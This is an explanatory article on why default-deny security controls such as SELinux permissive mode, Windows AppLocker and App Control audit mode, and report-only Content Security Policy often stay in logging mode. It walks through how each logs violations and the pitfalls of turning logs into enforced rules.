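# Why default-deny security controls stay in permissive, audit-only and report-only mode

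## What is logging mode, and why do default-deny controls have one?

A default-deny security control refuses every action that its rules do not explicitly allow. Many such controls also have a setting that lets those actions go ahead but records that they would have been refused. Depending on the product, this setting is called permissive, audit-only, report-only or monitor-only; "logging mode" here means any of these. Under enforcement, the control refuses the actions. Vendors present logging mode as a test to run before enforcement, but some controls stay in it for years or never leave it.

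### Default-deny and default-allow

An office computer might be set to run only 50 approved programs. The list of 50 is an allowlist (called a "whitelist" in older documents), and the full set of rules that the control applies is its policy. When an employee opens the word processor, which is on the list, it starts. If the employee clicks on an email attachment that contains an unlisted program, the computer refuses to run the program because nobody has approved it, even if it is harmless.

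Most computers instead use default-allow controls, which permit everything except what someone has already identified as harmful. Antivirus software is a familiar example. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with an allowlist, which permits known good activity and blocks the rest.

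Part of the case for default-deny is that the list of good programs is much shorter than the list of bad ones. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) counted about 15 applications in regular use on his computer and perhaps 20 or 30 more that he used every couple of months. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses. One person can hope to keep a list of approved programs complete, but nobody can keep a complete list of viruses, because attackers keep writing new ones. Ranum's figures are old and come from a security expert who knew what was on his machine, so they are a poor guide to how long a whole company's list would be. The argument still holds, because a virus that no antivirus firm has yet seen will run on a default-allow computer but not on one that runs only approved programs. Sedgewick and colleagues judge that an allowlist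 can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware.

If an antivirus list omits a harmful program, the program runs, quite possibly without anyone noticing. An employee whose harmless program is missing from an allowlist cannot work and calls the help desk. The second mistake is much better for security because it doesn't weaken the system's defences and is noticed quickly, but it interrupts somebody's work. When legitimate activity triggers a block, or a log entry while the control is only recording, the result is called a false positive.

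### Why an allowlist written in advance is incomplete

Suppose the administrator of the office computer draws up the 50 names by asking the staff what they use. They will mention the browser and the word processor, but may well forget the tool that the accountant opens once a year for the tax return. Microsoft notes in its guidance on application control for Windows that few companies manage all their applications centrally, and that the others need a long period of discovery before they can start deciding what to allow. IT executives likewise told Ranum that it would be impossible to know every application on a complicated network. He replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the technology is doing can't plan for capacity or disasters either, which is a fair criticism but doesn't help the administrator find the programs missing from the list.

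A program may also load libraries, run scripts and macros, and accept plug-ins, and most application control products can check at least some of these. An administrator who approves a spreadsheet program can easily miss an add-in that the sales team depends on.

Even a complete list of approved files goes out of date. A control can identify each file precisely by its cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents change. A security patch gives the file a new hash, so the control wrongly blocks the patched file as an unknown program, producing a false positive. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this can cause trouble for organisations that patch quickly, especially those that patch automatically.

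Looser rules need fewer corrections, but they let more through. The administrator can approve everything that a given publisher has signed, or everything in a given folder, and such rules usually survive an update. However, a publisher rule can admit old versions of a program that have known vulnerabilities, and a folder rule admits any malicious file that an attacker manages to place in the folder. The administrator can also name a trusted updater, such as the patch management software, whose files are added to the allowlist automatically. This saves a lot of work, but an attacker who takes over the updater can then get past the allowlist too.

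Websites have the same problem with scripts, the small programs that run inside a page. *10 years of watching the web* (2026) explains that anyone writing a strict policy has to know every script and style written directly into the pages, across all templates, outside suppliers and recently added tags, because a wrong guess breaks the site. The study was published by Report URI, a company that sells monitoring for website security policies.

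The difficulty varies a great deal between machines. Microsoft describes deployment as relatively straightforward on kiosks, point-of-sale terminals and call-centre computers, which do the same tasks every day, and as much more challenging on computers already in use, with years of installed software. Industrial control systems run a narrow range of software, which can make their allowlist easier to write than an office's. But they must keep working, so wrongly blocking even one program may be intolerable, and Sedgewick and colleagues advise careful analysis and testing before using an allowlist on them.

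Laboratory tests catch some of the omissions, but they are unlikely to catch the accountant's yearly tax tool, because the testers don't prepare tax returns. To find out what people run, the administrator has to monitor their work machines. An administrator who enforces an untested policy on those machines will learn about each omission from someone whose program was blocked.

### How logging mode fits in

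Logging mode gives the administrator that information without the interruptions. The control loads the policy and checks each action against it, as it would under enforcement. When it finds an action that enforcement would block, it allows the action and records it in a log as a logged violation. When the accountant opens the tax tool, program number 51, it starts normally, and the administrator later sees in the log that enforcement would have blocked it.

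In logging mode, the control stops nothing. Sedgewick and colleagues call audit mode "strictly informative", since it can record that malware ran but cannot prevent it. The computer with its 50 approved programs is in effect a default-allow machine that keeps a detailed log. Employees also have no reason to report mistakes in the policy. If it omits a program they need, the program still runs, and the omission stays in the policy until somebody reads the log.

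Three controls supply most of the evidence on how organisations use the mode:

- SELinux, an access control system for Linux that checks each process's actions against a central policy, has a permissive mode, which the configuration text of the Linux kernel sums up as "log everything, deny nothing".
- Application control on Windows, in the form of Microsoft's AppLocker and App Control for Business (formerly WDAC), has an audit-only mode that records which programs the policy would have blocked.
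- Content Security Policy (CSP), a header with which a website instructs the browser which scripts and other resources a page may load, has a report-only version that sends reports of violations and blocks nothing.

The documentation for all three presents logging as a step toward enforcement. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, the manual for a widely used commercial version of Linux, recommends permissive mode for troubleshooting, tells administrators to use it "temporarily", and notes that enforcing mode is the default after installation. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker Rule Enforcement* says the audit-only setting helps administrators determine which applications a policy affects before they enforce it. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a developer reference, describes the header as a way to test a policy, or fix violations of it, before the site enforces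 it.

### The intended sequence

The instructions differ in detail but follow much the same course.

1. Write the policy. For the office computer, the administrator can start from a vendor's information about known good programs, or scan a freshly installed machine and list what is on it.
2. Log violations. The administrator switches the policy on in logging mode, first on a few computers and then on more, and collects the entries in one place.
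3. Correct the policy or the software. The tax tool goes on the list. An unapproved game does not. Sometimes the better remedy is to change the program or the web page so that it no longer breaks the rule.
4. Enforce, again on a few machines first.
5. Keep logging. The enforcing control goes on recording what it blocks, and the administrator uses those records to catch new false positives as programs change.

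The third step takes judgement, because an administrator who approved everything in the log would create a policy that allows everything in use at the time, including any malware already on the machine. Sedgewick and colleagues similarly warn that an allowlist built by scanning a computer people have already used may include malicious software.

Organisations go through this sequence more than once. Microsoft describes it as a cycle to repeat whenever an organisation's applications or its view of what to trust changes, and in *Deploying Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policies* it asks administrators to run every policy change in audit mode before enforcing it. Some products can also enforce one part of a policy while only logging another. Finding a control in logging mode at a single point in time is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, because the control may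 be in the middle of an ordinary test. Telling a test from a permanent arrangement requires the control's history or some knowledge of what the organisation intended.

The instructions give little guidance on when to leave logging mode. Red Hat's procedure for turning SELinux back on tells the administrator to switch to enforcing mode if there are no denials in the log. Microsoft's condition is less strict. The administrator repeats the corrections until the remaining events match expectations, and those events can include violations that the organisation wants to block. Microsoft also advises setting success criteria in advance for each group of computers. NIST's announcement of its guide described a second round of monitoring after the corrections, to confirm that operations were running well. These conditions all depend on the state of the log, and none sets a deadline. If the log never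 reaches the required state, the procedure gives the administrator no reason to leave logging mode.

### An unfinished job or a sensible decision?

There are two ways to read a control that never leaves logging mode.

One explanation is that the organisation did the easy, safe part of the job, meant to come back, and did not. Report URI takes this view of web security settings in general, saying that "nobody circled back after the initial setup". Its evidence includes DMARC, a record that tells mail receivers how to treat messages that fail checks on the sender's domain. Slightly more than half of the sites that publish a DMARC record have left it in monitor-only mode, which shows that the setting is common but not why. Report URI also sells a remedy for neglected policies, and its own account of CSP complicates the explanation, since it considers it rational for a site to keep a weak rule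 when removing it blindly might break a page.

A control may also stay in logging mode because the organisation ran the test, saw how much legitimate activity enforcement would stop, and decided that the protection was not worth the disruption. Some official guidance allows for this. Sedgewick and colleagues, who otherwise treat audit mode as a preliminary step, give the example of an organisation that blocks unauthorised programs on its higher-risk computers and only monitors them on the lower-risk ones, and they want such decisions written into policy. They also advise organisations with trained staff and built-in tools to use an allowlist "at least in a monitoring mode". Microsoft suggests an audit-mode policy as one option for employee-owned devices. Logs have other uses too, such as providing an inventory of what runs on each machine.

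Microsoft built the decision whether to enforce into Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs. The feature starts in an evaluation mode, in which it observes activity on the device. According to Microsoft, it then switches to enforcement if the device is a good fit, or turns itself off if it would get in the user's way too often. Turning off is a normal outcome, but it still ends the evaluation, whereas a control may be left in logging mode without anyone having decided whether to enforce it.

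In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) traced the use of CSP on 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018 and found that many sites tested a policy in report-only mode but never enforced one, "presumably due to its complexity". They also surveyed site operators and concluded that many had run into that complexity and given up. This doesn't establish whether enforcement was feasible, because an operator who gave up might have finished with another month of work, or might have learned correctly that enforcement was impractical for the site.

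What organisations do with their logs would be better evidence. If the job is merely unfinished, you would expect unread logs, no record of a decision, and a fairly quick move to enforcement once someone provides staff or a deadline. If enforcement really would be too burdensome, false positives should continue after repeated corrections, and someone should be able to say who decided to stop and why. A control can also move from one situation to the other. For example, an organisation may decide, on good evidence, that enforcement is too burdensome this year, then never reconsider after replacing the software that made it so.

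## What do SELinux and Windows application control do when they only log?

SELinux restricts what a running process may do, while the two Windows controls restrict which programs may run. All three check actions in logging mode much as they do under enforcement, but their logs differ in detail, and so does the work needed to turn those logs into an enforced policy.

### How SELinux handles one request

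Suppose Anna has an account on a Linux server and keeps a page called notes.html in her home directory. When a visitor to the server's website asks for the page, the web server program, Apache, tries to read the file.

1. Linux first checks the ordinary file permissions, with which users control access to the files they own. If these bar Apache, the request fails at once. SELinux does not check it and logs nothing, as Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains.
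2. If the permissions allow the access, SELinux reads two labels, one on the Apache process and one on the file. A label has several fields, and the type is usually the one that matters. Apache's process has the type `httpd_t`, and files in home directories have the type `user_home_t`.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that lets an `httpd_t` process read a `user_home_t` file. Each rule names the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of the object (a file, a directory or a network socket, for example) and the operations it allows.
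4. If no rule allows the access, the policy's answer is no. An administrator can turn on a setting that lets Apache into home directories, but suppose that nobody has done so here.
5. SELinux writes an entry to the audit log. It then refuses the access or lets it go ahead, depending on the mode.

SELinux keeps its decisions in a cache, the Access Vector Cache or AVC, and administrators call the log entries AVC messages. The one for Anna's page would look roughly like this, without the time and the process number:

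```
avc: denied { read } comm="httpd" name="notes.html"
scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
tcontext=unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0
tclass=file permissive=0
```

Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* explains how to read such an entry. The braces contain the operation that the policy does not allow, and `comm` gives the name of the program. `scontext` (source context) gives the label of the process, `tcontext` (target context) the label of the file, and `tclass` the class of the object. An administrator can use these fields to see what Apache tried to do, but not why it tried to do it.

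The example is slightly simplified. Apache also has to pass through the directories above the file and look up the file's status before reading it, and SELinux checks each of these operations separately.

### The same request when enforcing, permissive and disabled

Under enforcement, Apache gets a "permission denied" error and the visitor does not get the page.

In permissive mode, SELinux checks the same rule and reaches the same decision, but it lets Apache read the file and logs a message that still contains the word "denied". To find out whether the access failed, an administrator has to check the `permissive` field at the end of the message or the accompanying system call record. Red Hat publishes two of these system call records for the same web server and file. The one logged in enforcing mode contains `success=no`. The one logged after an administrator switched Apache to permissive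 mode contains `success=yes`, even though the accompanying AVC message still reports a denial.

If SELinux is disabled, it loads no policy, checks and logs nothing, and doesn't label new files. The visitor gets the page either way, so for this request permissive mode only adds a log entry and keeps the labelling system running, without protecting anything. Red Hat nevertheless prefers permissive mode to disabling SELinux.

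A server can be in enforcing mode while SELinux does little to confine the program that the organisation cares about most. The configuration file in Red Hat's manual describes the default policy as "targeted", meaning that it protects selected processes. Red Hat says an organisation can run its own custom application in enforcing mode by writing a policy for it or by running it in a domain called `unconfined_service_t`. SELinux places few restrictions on processes in that domain.

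### What the permissive log contains

SELinux's permissive mode is useful for writing a policy because one run of an application can reveal more missing rules than it would under enforcement. Under enforcement, an application that cannot read a directory may stop there, and SELinux logs a single message. In permissive mode, the application goes on to open the files inside, and SELinux logs a message for each further access that the policy does not allow.

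However, Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* states that each AVC "is logged only once" in this mode. Elsewhere, Red Hat says that only the first in a series of identical denials is logged. Either way, 10,000 visitors could request Anna's page and produce only one log message. The administrator learns that a rule is missing, but not whether its absence would affect one visitor a year or thousands a day. Red Hat's `aureport` tool lists how many times each denial occurred, and those counts will be too low in permissive mode.

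Some denials never reach the log. Programs and system libraries often ask for more access than they need, so standard policies include "dontaudit" rules, which refuse the access without logging it. An administrator can temporarily turn these rules off to see every denial, but then has to sort the harmless requests from the rest.

An empty log may also mean that the logging service has stopped, so Red Hat tells administrators in its troubleshooting instructions to check whether the audit service is running if they find no messages.

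### Making one domain permissive

An administrator who wants to know what access Apache needs can make SELinux permissive for Apache alone. The command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` does this by making Apache's process type, also called its domain, permissive, while SELinux continues to enforce the policy on other processes. Red Hat explains that anyone developing a policy for a new application used to have to put the entire machine in permissive mode, which put the whole system at risk. With only Apache's domain permissive, SELinux does not restrict an attacker who takes over Apache, but it still restricts one who takes over a confined mail server.

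A permissive domain is easier to overlook than a permissive system. `getenforce` reports only the system-wide mode, so it can return "Enforcing" while some domains are permissive. The administrator has to list those domains with a separate command.

An administrator can switch a running system to permissive mode with the command `setenforce 0`, but the change lasts only until the next restart. Permissive mode set in the configuration file lasts until someone edits the file, and a permissive domain stays permissive until someone removes the setting.

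### Turning log entries into rules

The quickest way to deal with the messages is a tool called `audit2allow`. It reads the denials in the log and writes rules that would allow them. For Anna's page, the result would be something like this:

```
allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;
```

The rule doesn't name Anna or notes.html, because SELinux rules apply to types. Although it came from one log entry about one page, it would let Apache read every file with the type `user_home_t` in every home directory on the server, as long as the other checks allowed it.

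Red Hat advises checking the labels before turning to `audit2allow`. For instance, if an administrator writes web pages in a home directory and moves them to the website's directory with `mv`, the pages can keep the type `user_home_t`, and SELinux will then stop Apache from reading them. The right remedy is `restorecon`, which leaves the policy unchanged and gives the files the type it expects in that directory.

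Next, an administrator can check whether someone has changed how a service runs without updating SELinux to match. To let Apache connect to a database, the administrator can turn on a ready-made setting, and if Apache has moved to an unusual network port, they can add that port to the policy.

Red Hat's diagnostic tool, `sealert`, ranks possible fixes by confidence. In one example, Apache could not read a file because the file was labeled for Samba, a file-sharing service. The tool gave a confidence score of 92.2 to restoring the file's normal label and 1.41 to generating a new rule with `audit2allow`.

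A policy sometimes needs new rules because it doesn't allow something that an application legitimately does. For example, a new version of a database program may behave in ways that the policy's writers did not foresee. Red Hat recommends `audit2allow` for such cases, but in the same manual it tells customers not to write their own rules and to use only those that Red Hat provides, since its production support doesn't cover custom rules. This is awkward for an organisation with unusual software, especially if nobody on its staff knows SELinux well.

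The more serious danger is that the log may contain an attack. Suppose the request for notes.html came from an intruder who had taken over Apache and was searching the home directories. The AVC message would look the same. An administrator who ran `audit2allow` on the whole log would permit the intruder's access even under enforcement. Permissive mode makes this worse because the intruder can continue past the first forbidden step and leave a message for each later one, so the generated rules might cover the entire attack.

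Red Hat says that most denials are signs of misconfiguration, so an administrator who treats them as harmless will usually be right. But it warns that an application asking for major privileges may be compromised, and advises investigating with intrusion detection tools. `audit2allow` cannot distinguish misconfiguration from compromise, so somebody has to read the entries before turning them into rules.

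### Wrong labels and the return to enforcement

SELinux can make the right decision only if the labels are right. Red Hat warns that users and processes may label files incorrectly while a system is in permissive mode. When the administrator later switches to enforcing mode, SELinux may block legitimate activity even though the rules are correct.

The same manual says that the system creates labels correctly in permissive mode, which seems to contradict the warning. Both can be true if the system gives new files the usual labels but does not stop users and processes from acting in ways that produce wrong ones. In Red Hat's example, a mislabelled program may start a mislabelled process, which may in turn create mislabelled files. Under enforcement, SELinux might have stopped the process early, and somebody would have looked into it. In permissive mode, the process can keep creating such files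 for as long as the mode lasts.

When an administrator re-enables SELinux after disabling it, the system automatically relabels all files. Red Hat describes no automatic relabelling when a system switches from permissive to enforcing mode, but the administrator can request it by running `fixfiles -F onboot` and restarting. Red Hat advises doing that restart in permissive mode, because an enforcing system may fail to boot if files it needs during startup have no labels.

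### How the Windows controls identify a program

AppLocker and App Control for Business check files when somebody tries to run or install them. AppLocker, the older control, now receives only security fixes, and App Control is the preferred system, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*. AppLocker can apply different rules to different users, whereas an App Control policy covers every user of the computer.

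The administrator wants to add the accountant's tax tool to the 50 approved programs on the office computer. Both controls offer three main ways to identify the tool.

- A hash rule approves one exact version of the file.
- A publisher rule relies on the maker's digital signature. It can approve everything from that maker, or be as narrow as one file of one product. It can also require a minimum version, so that updates run but old versions with known vulnerabilities do not. The administrator cannot write a publisher rule for an unsigned program.
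- A path rule approves whatever is in a certain location. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* advises against using one for a folder that ordinary users can write to. App Control adds a safeguard: when a file runs, it checks by default that only administrators can write to the approved location.

Organisations often need to combine different types of rule. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* gives the example of a department whose servers run signed commercial software and one unsigned internal application. The administrator uses publisher rules for the commercial software and a hash rule for the internal application, and logs violations before enforcing the policy. The hash rule causes little work because the internal application rarely changes.

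### How an administrator sets audit mode

AppLocker sorts its rules into five collections: executable files, scripts, Windows Installer files, packaged apps (the format used by the Microsoft Store) and DLLs (code libraries that programs load). It allows every file of a given kind until the collection for that kind contains a rule, and then treats the collection as default-deny.

The administrator sets each AppLocker rule collection to "Audit only" or "Enforce rules". An organisation can therefore enforce its rules for executable files while it is still only logging scripts, but it cannot enforce one rule and log another in the same collection. Despite its name, the "Not configured" setting also enforces any rules in the collection, unless a policy with higher precedence sets it to audit only. Microsoft recommends avoiding this setting because it confuses people.

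In App Control, audit mode is option 3 in the policy file, and new policies include it by default. TanTran (2021) points out in a Microsoft blog post, *DEPLOYING WINDOWS 10 APPLICATION CONTROL POLICY*, that there is no "enforced" option. The administrator enforces the policy by deleting option 3.

A Red Hat system enforces its SELinux policy by default, while a new App Control policy only logs until someone deletes the audit mode option. By default, an App Control policy also covers only code that runs in the Windows kernel, such as drivers, so it would not check the tax tool unless the administrator turned on option 0.

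### What Windows writes to the event log

If the App Control policy omits the tax tool and is in audit mode, the tool starts and Windows writes event 3076. Under enforcement the tool does not start, and Windows writes event 3077. Microsoft's *Understanding Application Control events* and Microsoft's *Using Event Viewer with AppLocker* give the following numbers for the main events:

| Control | Kind of file | Event in audit mode | Event under enforcement |
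|---|---|---|---|
| App Control | Programs, DLLs and drivers | 3076 | 3077 |
| App Control | Scripts and MSI installers | 8028 | 8029 |
| App Control | Packaged apps | 8039 | 8040 |
| AppLocker | Programs and DLLs | 8003 | 8004 |
| AppLocker | Scripts and MSI installers | 8006 | 8007 |
| AppLocker | Packaged apps | 8021, 8024 | 8022, 8025 |

The separate event numbers make it harder to mistake a logged violation for a block than in SELinux, whose messages contain the word "denied" in both cases. A 3076 event includes the file's name, location, version and hash, the process involved and the name of the policy, according to an administrator's guide on the blog petervanderwoude.nl. A related event, 3089, contains information about the file's signatures, which the administrator needs to write a publisher rule.

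Administrators can also use Windows logs to find the programs that enforcement would interrupt most often. Microsoft's *Test and update an AppLocker policy* describes a command that counts the events for each file that the policy did not allow. A tool that an accountant runs once a year would rank low by this count, however important it was.

AppLocker also writes an event for each file that it allows, so its logs grow quickly. Microsoft suggests that organisations which collect events centrally could collect only those with the level "Error", or stop collecting that log. This is reasonable under enforcement, when AppLocker records blocked files as errors, but in audit mode it records violations as warnings. An organisation that followed the advice while still in audit mode would discard the entries it needed to correct its policy.

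AppLocker also depends on the Windows Application Identity service. If the service is not running on a computer, the policy does not apply there, so a lack of recorded violations may only mean that AppLocker wasn't checking for them.

Windows has a counterpart to `audit2allow`. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* describes a command that turns logged violations into new rules, which the administrator can merge with the existing policy. The command tries to identify each file by its publisher, name and version, and can fall back on its hash. These rules are narrower than the SELinux rule for home directories, but they can still cover malware, so Microsoft tells administrators to review them before use. The command also skips any file that is no longer on the disk, which would leave out both malware that had deleted itself and a legitimate installer that had cleaned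 up after finishing.

### Rules without an audit mode

Audit mode does not cover everything that an enforced policy does, and in a few cases it blocks things itself.

Administrators can apparently now audit AppLocker's DLL rules. Microsoft's older *Configure an AppLocker Policy for Audit Only*, which covers Windows 8, Windows 8.1 and the server versions of the same period, states that DLL rules have no audit mode. The newer version of the page no longer contains that statement. In Microsoft's current list of AppLocker events, event 8003 indicates that AppLocker would have blocked an `.exe` or `.dll` file under enforcement. Microsoft does not explain whether the software changed or the old note was wrong. The DLL collection is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on needs rules covering every DLL that any approved program uses.

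On older versions of Windows, App Control enforces one of its options even if the rest of the policy is in audit mode. Option 19, Dynamic Code Security, checks code that programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform load or generate while running. According to Microsoft, this option has an audit mode only on Windows 11 version 24H2, Windows Server 2025 and later versions. Blocking such code usually stops or crashes the program that tried to load it, so an administrator who believed the policy was only logging could interrupt people's work.

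According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, some script hosts, the programs that run scripts, may block code or run it with fewer privileges even in audit mode. Conversely, under enforcement, PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, may run an unapproved script in a restricted form while the log records it as blocked. Most script hosts from other companies do not work with App Control.

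Another check runs only under enforcement and has no audit mode. .NET refuses to load a COM object, a component that lets programs work together, if the object's registered identifier does not match the one Windows calculates from its code. Windows does not log the refusal, and the administrator cannot turn the check off. An organisation could therefore correct every violation in its audit log and still find that a program fails on the first day of enforcement.

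Audit mode can also make a computer slower than enforcement. When a file passes an enforced policy, App Control stores the result and reuses it the next time the file runs. It does not do this for policies in audit mode, and Microsoft says the difference may be noticeable in some cases.

### Combining policies and moving through groups of devices

Since Windows 10 version 1903, a computer can have several App Control policies at once. Microsoft's *Use multiple App Control for Business Policies* distinguishes base policies from supplemental policies, which add to a base policy's allowlist. A program may run if either the base policy or its supplemental policy allows it. The office might have a base policy with the 50 programs that everyone uses and a supplemental policy with the accounts department's tax tool. A supplemental policy always has the same mode as its base policy.

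If Windows enforces two base policies, a program must be on both allowlists to run. If one is in audit mode, only the enforced policy can block a program, and Windows logs what the other would have blocked. This lets an organisation enforce a loose policy while testing a stricter one. For example, it could enforce a policy that allows all software from 20 publishers and log violations of one that allows only particular products. An enforced policy may therefore still be protecting a computer that has another policy in audit mode.

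Microsoft's *Enforce Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policies* illustrates the final step with a fictional healthcare company. Its IT lead has corrected the policy until only expected audit events remain. She copies the policy, gives the copy a new identifier and deletes option 3 from it. Because of the new identifier, she can deploy the enforced copy alongside the audit policy and keep tightening the audit policy. If she had supplemental policies, she would need to copy those too, since each belongs to one base policy.

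Microsoft uses the term "deployment rings" for groups of devices that receive a policy one after another. The administrator extends the policy to the next ring only if the logged events match what the policy should block. TanTran suggests three rings, for initial testing, user acceptance testing, and production.

For the first ring of computers under enforcement, Microsoft strongly recommends two safety options. Option 9 lets a user disable enforcement for a single startup, from a menu that appears before Windows loads. Option 10 switches the policy back to audit mode if it blocks a driver that Windows needs to start. The administrator can remove both once the ring has run without trouble. If option 10 stays on, a faulty driver rule can return a computer to audit mode without anyone deciding to do so.

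Microsoft's *Deploy the AppLocker policy into production* says that different business groups may need different settings, so an organisation could enforce the policy for its call centre and only log violations for its software developers.

The table compares the settings and the change that each needs before it can block anything.

| Setting | What it records | What it lets through | What must change to enforce |
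|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux, whole system permissive | Accesses that the policy does not allow, with repeats logged once and some harmless requests left out | Everything that ordinary Linux permissions allow | Correct the labels and rules, then set the system to enforcing |
| SELinux, one permissive domain | The same, for processes in that domain | Everything that ordinary permissions allow those processes to do | Correct the labels and rules, then remove the domain's permissive setting |
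| AppLocker, audit only | Files that the rules would block, and files that they allow | All files in the collections set to audit only | Change each collection to "Enforce rules" |
| App Control, audit mode | Files that the policy would block | Nearly all files, apart from some scripts and, on older Windows versions, some .NET code | Delete option 3 from the base policy and deploy it again |

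## What does a report-only Content Security Policy do?

SELinux and the Windows controls run on machines that the organisation manages. With Content Security Policy, the website's operator writes the policy, but the visitor's browser applies it. The operator learns about violations only if browsers send reports.

### Cross-site scripting

Suppose an online shop, shop.example, lets customers review its products. An attacker submits a script as a review, and the shop's software puts it into the product page without making it harmless. Every later visitor's browser receives the script as part of the page and runs it with the same access as the shop's own code. The script could copy the card number a visitor types in and send it to the attacker. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

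The shop's main defence is to check what customers submit and to encode it so that browsers treat it as text. The current draft of the CSP standard, W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), describes CSP as a further layer that reduces the harm if an attacker gets a script into the page anyway. (W3C is the body that publishes many of the web's technical standards.)

### How the browser checks each script

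The shop sends its policy in a header along with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; report-to csp
```

Semicolons separate the directives. `script-src` lists the permitted sources of scripts, and `'self'` stands for the shop's own site. `report-to` gives the name of a place to send reports. Other directives cover images, fonts, network connections and so on, and `default-src` lists the permitted sources for any of these without its own directive. The shop's policy has no `default-src`, so the browser will load images from anywhere. CSP is default-deny only for the kinds of content a policy covers, which is why W3C suggests starting with `default-src 'none'` and adding what the page needs.

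The product page contains three scripts:

```
<script src="/cart.js"></script>
<script>greetCustomer();</script>
<script src="https://stats.example.net/count.js"></script>
```

The shopping cart script comes from the shop's own server. The greeting is an inline script, so its code is written directly into the page. The visitor counter comes from another company.

The shop put all three there on purpose, but its policy allows only the cart. The counter violates the policy because its server is not on the list. The greeting violates it because it is an inline script, and `script-src` disallows all inline scripts unless the policy makes an exception. The rule exists because a browser cannot tell whether an attacker injected an inline script, according to W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2016).

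To test the policy, the shop sends the same text in a header called `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`. The browser then goes through these steps:

1. Before it fetches an external script, it compares the script's address with every report-only policy on the page and reports any violation.
2. It compares the address with every enforced policy. If one of them does not allow the script, the browser reports the violation and does not fetch the script.
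3. If the script's server redirects the request to another address, the browser checks that address too.
4. It checks an inline script just before running it. It reports a violation of either kind of policy, but blocks the script only if it violates an enforced one.

The rules for deciding what counts as a violation are the same under both headers, but the results differ:

| Script | Under the enforcing header | Under the report-only header |
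|---|---|---|
| Cart, from the shop's server | Runs, no report | Runs, no report |
| Greeting, inline | Does not run, browser sends a report | Runs, browser sends a report |
| Counter, from another company | Browser does not fetch it and sends a report | Runs, browser sends a report |

Under the report-only header, the browser runs both the greeting and the attacker's inline script in the review. It would block both if the policy were enforced.

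Like SELinux's permissive mode, the report-only header can reveal more violations than enforcement would, because the counter still runs and the browser also reports any forbidden scripts the counter loads.

A site cannot use report-only mode to test every policy it can enforce. Browsers ignore the `sandbox` directive, which restricts what a page can do, when it appears in a report-only header. They also ignore a report-only policy written into the page itself, in a `<meta>` element, although they accept an enforced policy there. Someone who can edit a site's pages but not its server settings therefore cannot test a policy on visitors before enforcing it.

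### What a violation report contains

For the counter, the main parts of the report would look like this:

```
{
  "type": "csp-violation",
  "body": {
    "documentURL": "https://shop.example/lamp",
    "blockedURL": "https://stats.example.net/count.js",
    "effectiveDirective": "script-src-elem",
    "originalPolicy": "script-src 'self'; report-to csp",
    "disposition": "report",
    "statusCode": 200
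  }
}
```

- `documentURL` is the page that the visitor was viewing, and `statusCode` is the server's response code for it.
- `blockedURL` is the script that violated the policy. The field has this name even when the browser blocked nothing, much as SELinux writes "denied" for an access that it allowed. For an inline script it contains only the word "inline", as in a sample report among the browser tests of WebKit, the engine behind Safari.
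- `effectiveDirective` is the rule that the script violated. The browser uses the more specific name `script-src-elem` for scripts in `<script>` elements, even if the policy contains only the general `script-src`.
- `originalPolicy` is the full text of the policy.
- `disposition` is "enforce" or "report", depending on the header.

Browsers also send an older format with names such as `blocked-uri`, according to http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*, a reference page for web developers.

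According to MDN's *CSPViolationReport*, a violation report marked "report" means the browser did not block the request. That holds if the report-only policy is the only one. If the site also enforces a policy that forbids the same script, the browser blocks the script but still sends a report marked "report" for the report-only policy. The administrator therefore has to know about both policies to tell whether the script ran.

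It can also be hard to identify the script from a report, because the greeting and the attacker's script both appear as "inline". If the shop adds `'report-sample'` to the directive, each report includes the first 40 characters of the inline script, which may be enough to tell them apart. W3C warns that an attacker controls the contents of this sample, so a dashboard that displays it carelessly could itself be open to script injection.

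Redirects can mislead the administrator too. Suppose the shop adds stats.example.net to its list, but that server redirects the request to another company's server. The second server is not on the list, so the violations continue, but the reports still give the stats.example.net address, which the policy now allows. W3C deliberately left the redirect's destination out of the reports because it could contain private information such as a session identifier.

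### A report-only header with no reporting address

The `report-to csp` in the shop's policy is only a name. The shop has to supply the address in another header:

```
Reporting-Endpoints: csp="https://shop.example/reports"
```

A report-only policy does not block anything. If it also has no reporting directive, the browser still checks every script but has nowhere to send the results. WebKit prints a warning in the developer console that such a policy "will have no effect".

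If the shop's report-only policy gives no address for reports, violations still appear in the developer console, as CentralCSP's *CSP enforce vs report-only mode* points out, so a developer testing the page can see them. Under W3C's rules, the browser also signals each violation inside the page, where the shop's own code could detect it and send it to the shop. Without such code, the shop learns nothing from its visitors' browsers.

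Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used a report-only policy that could not send reports on its own bug tracker. In *BMO triggers Browser Console error*, the contributor dholbert reported a Firefox warning that the site's policy "will not block and cannot report violations". A reply explained that the team had turned on report-only mode for all pages that previously had no CSP, so that the problems on them could be fixed. The developers could look for violations in their own browsers, but the policy could not send them reports from users' browsers.

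`report-to` is replacing an older directive, `report-uri`, which contains the reporting address itself. MDN uses both in its example because some browsers do not yet support `report-to`. Browsers that do support it ignore `report-uri` when both are present, so if the shop misspells the name in `report-to`, it loses reports from those browsers even if the address in `report-uri` still works.

### Enforcing one policy while testing another

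A site can send both headers with the same page. The shop might enforce a policy that allows its current scripts and test one that allows only scripts from its own server:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'
  https://stats.example.net
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'self';
  report-to csp
```

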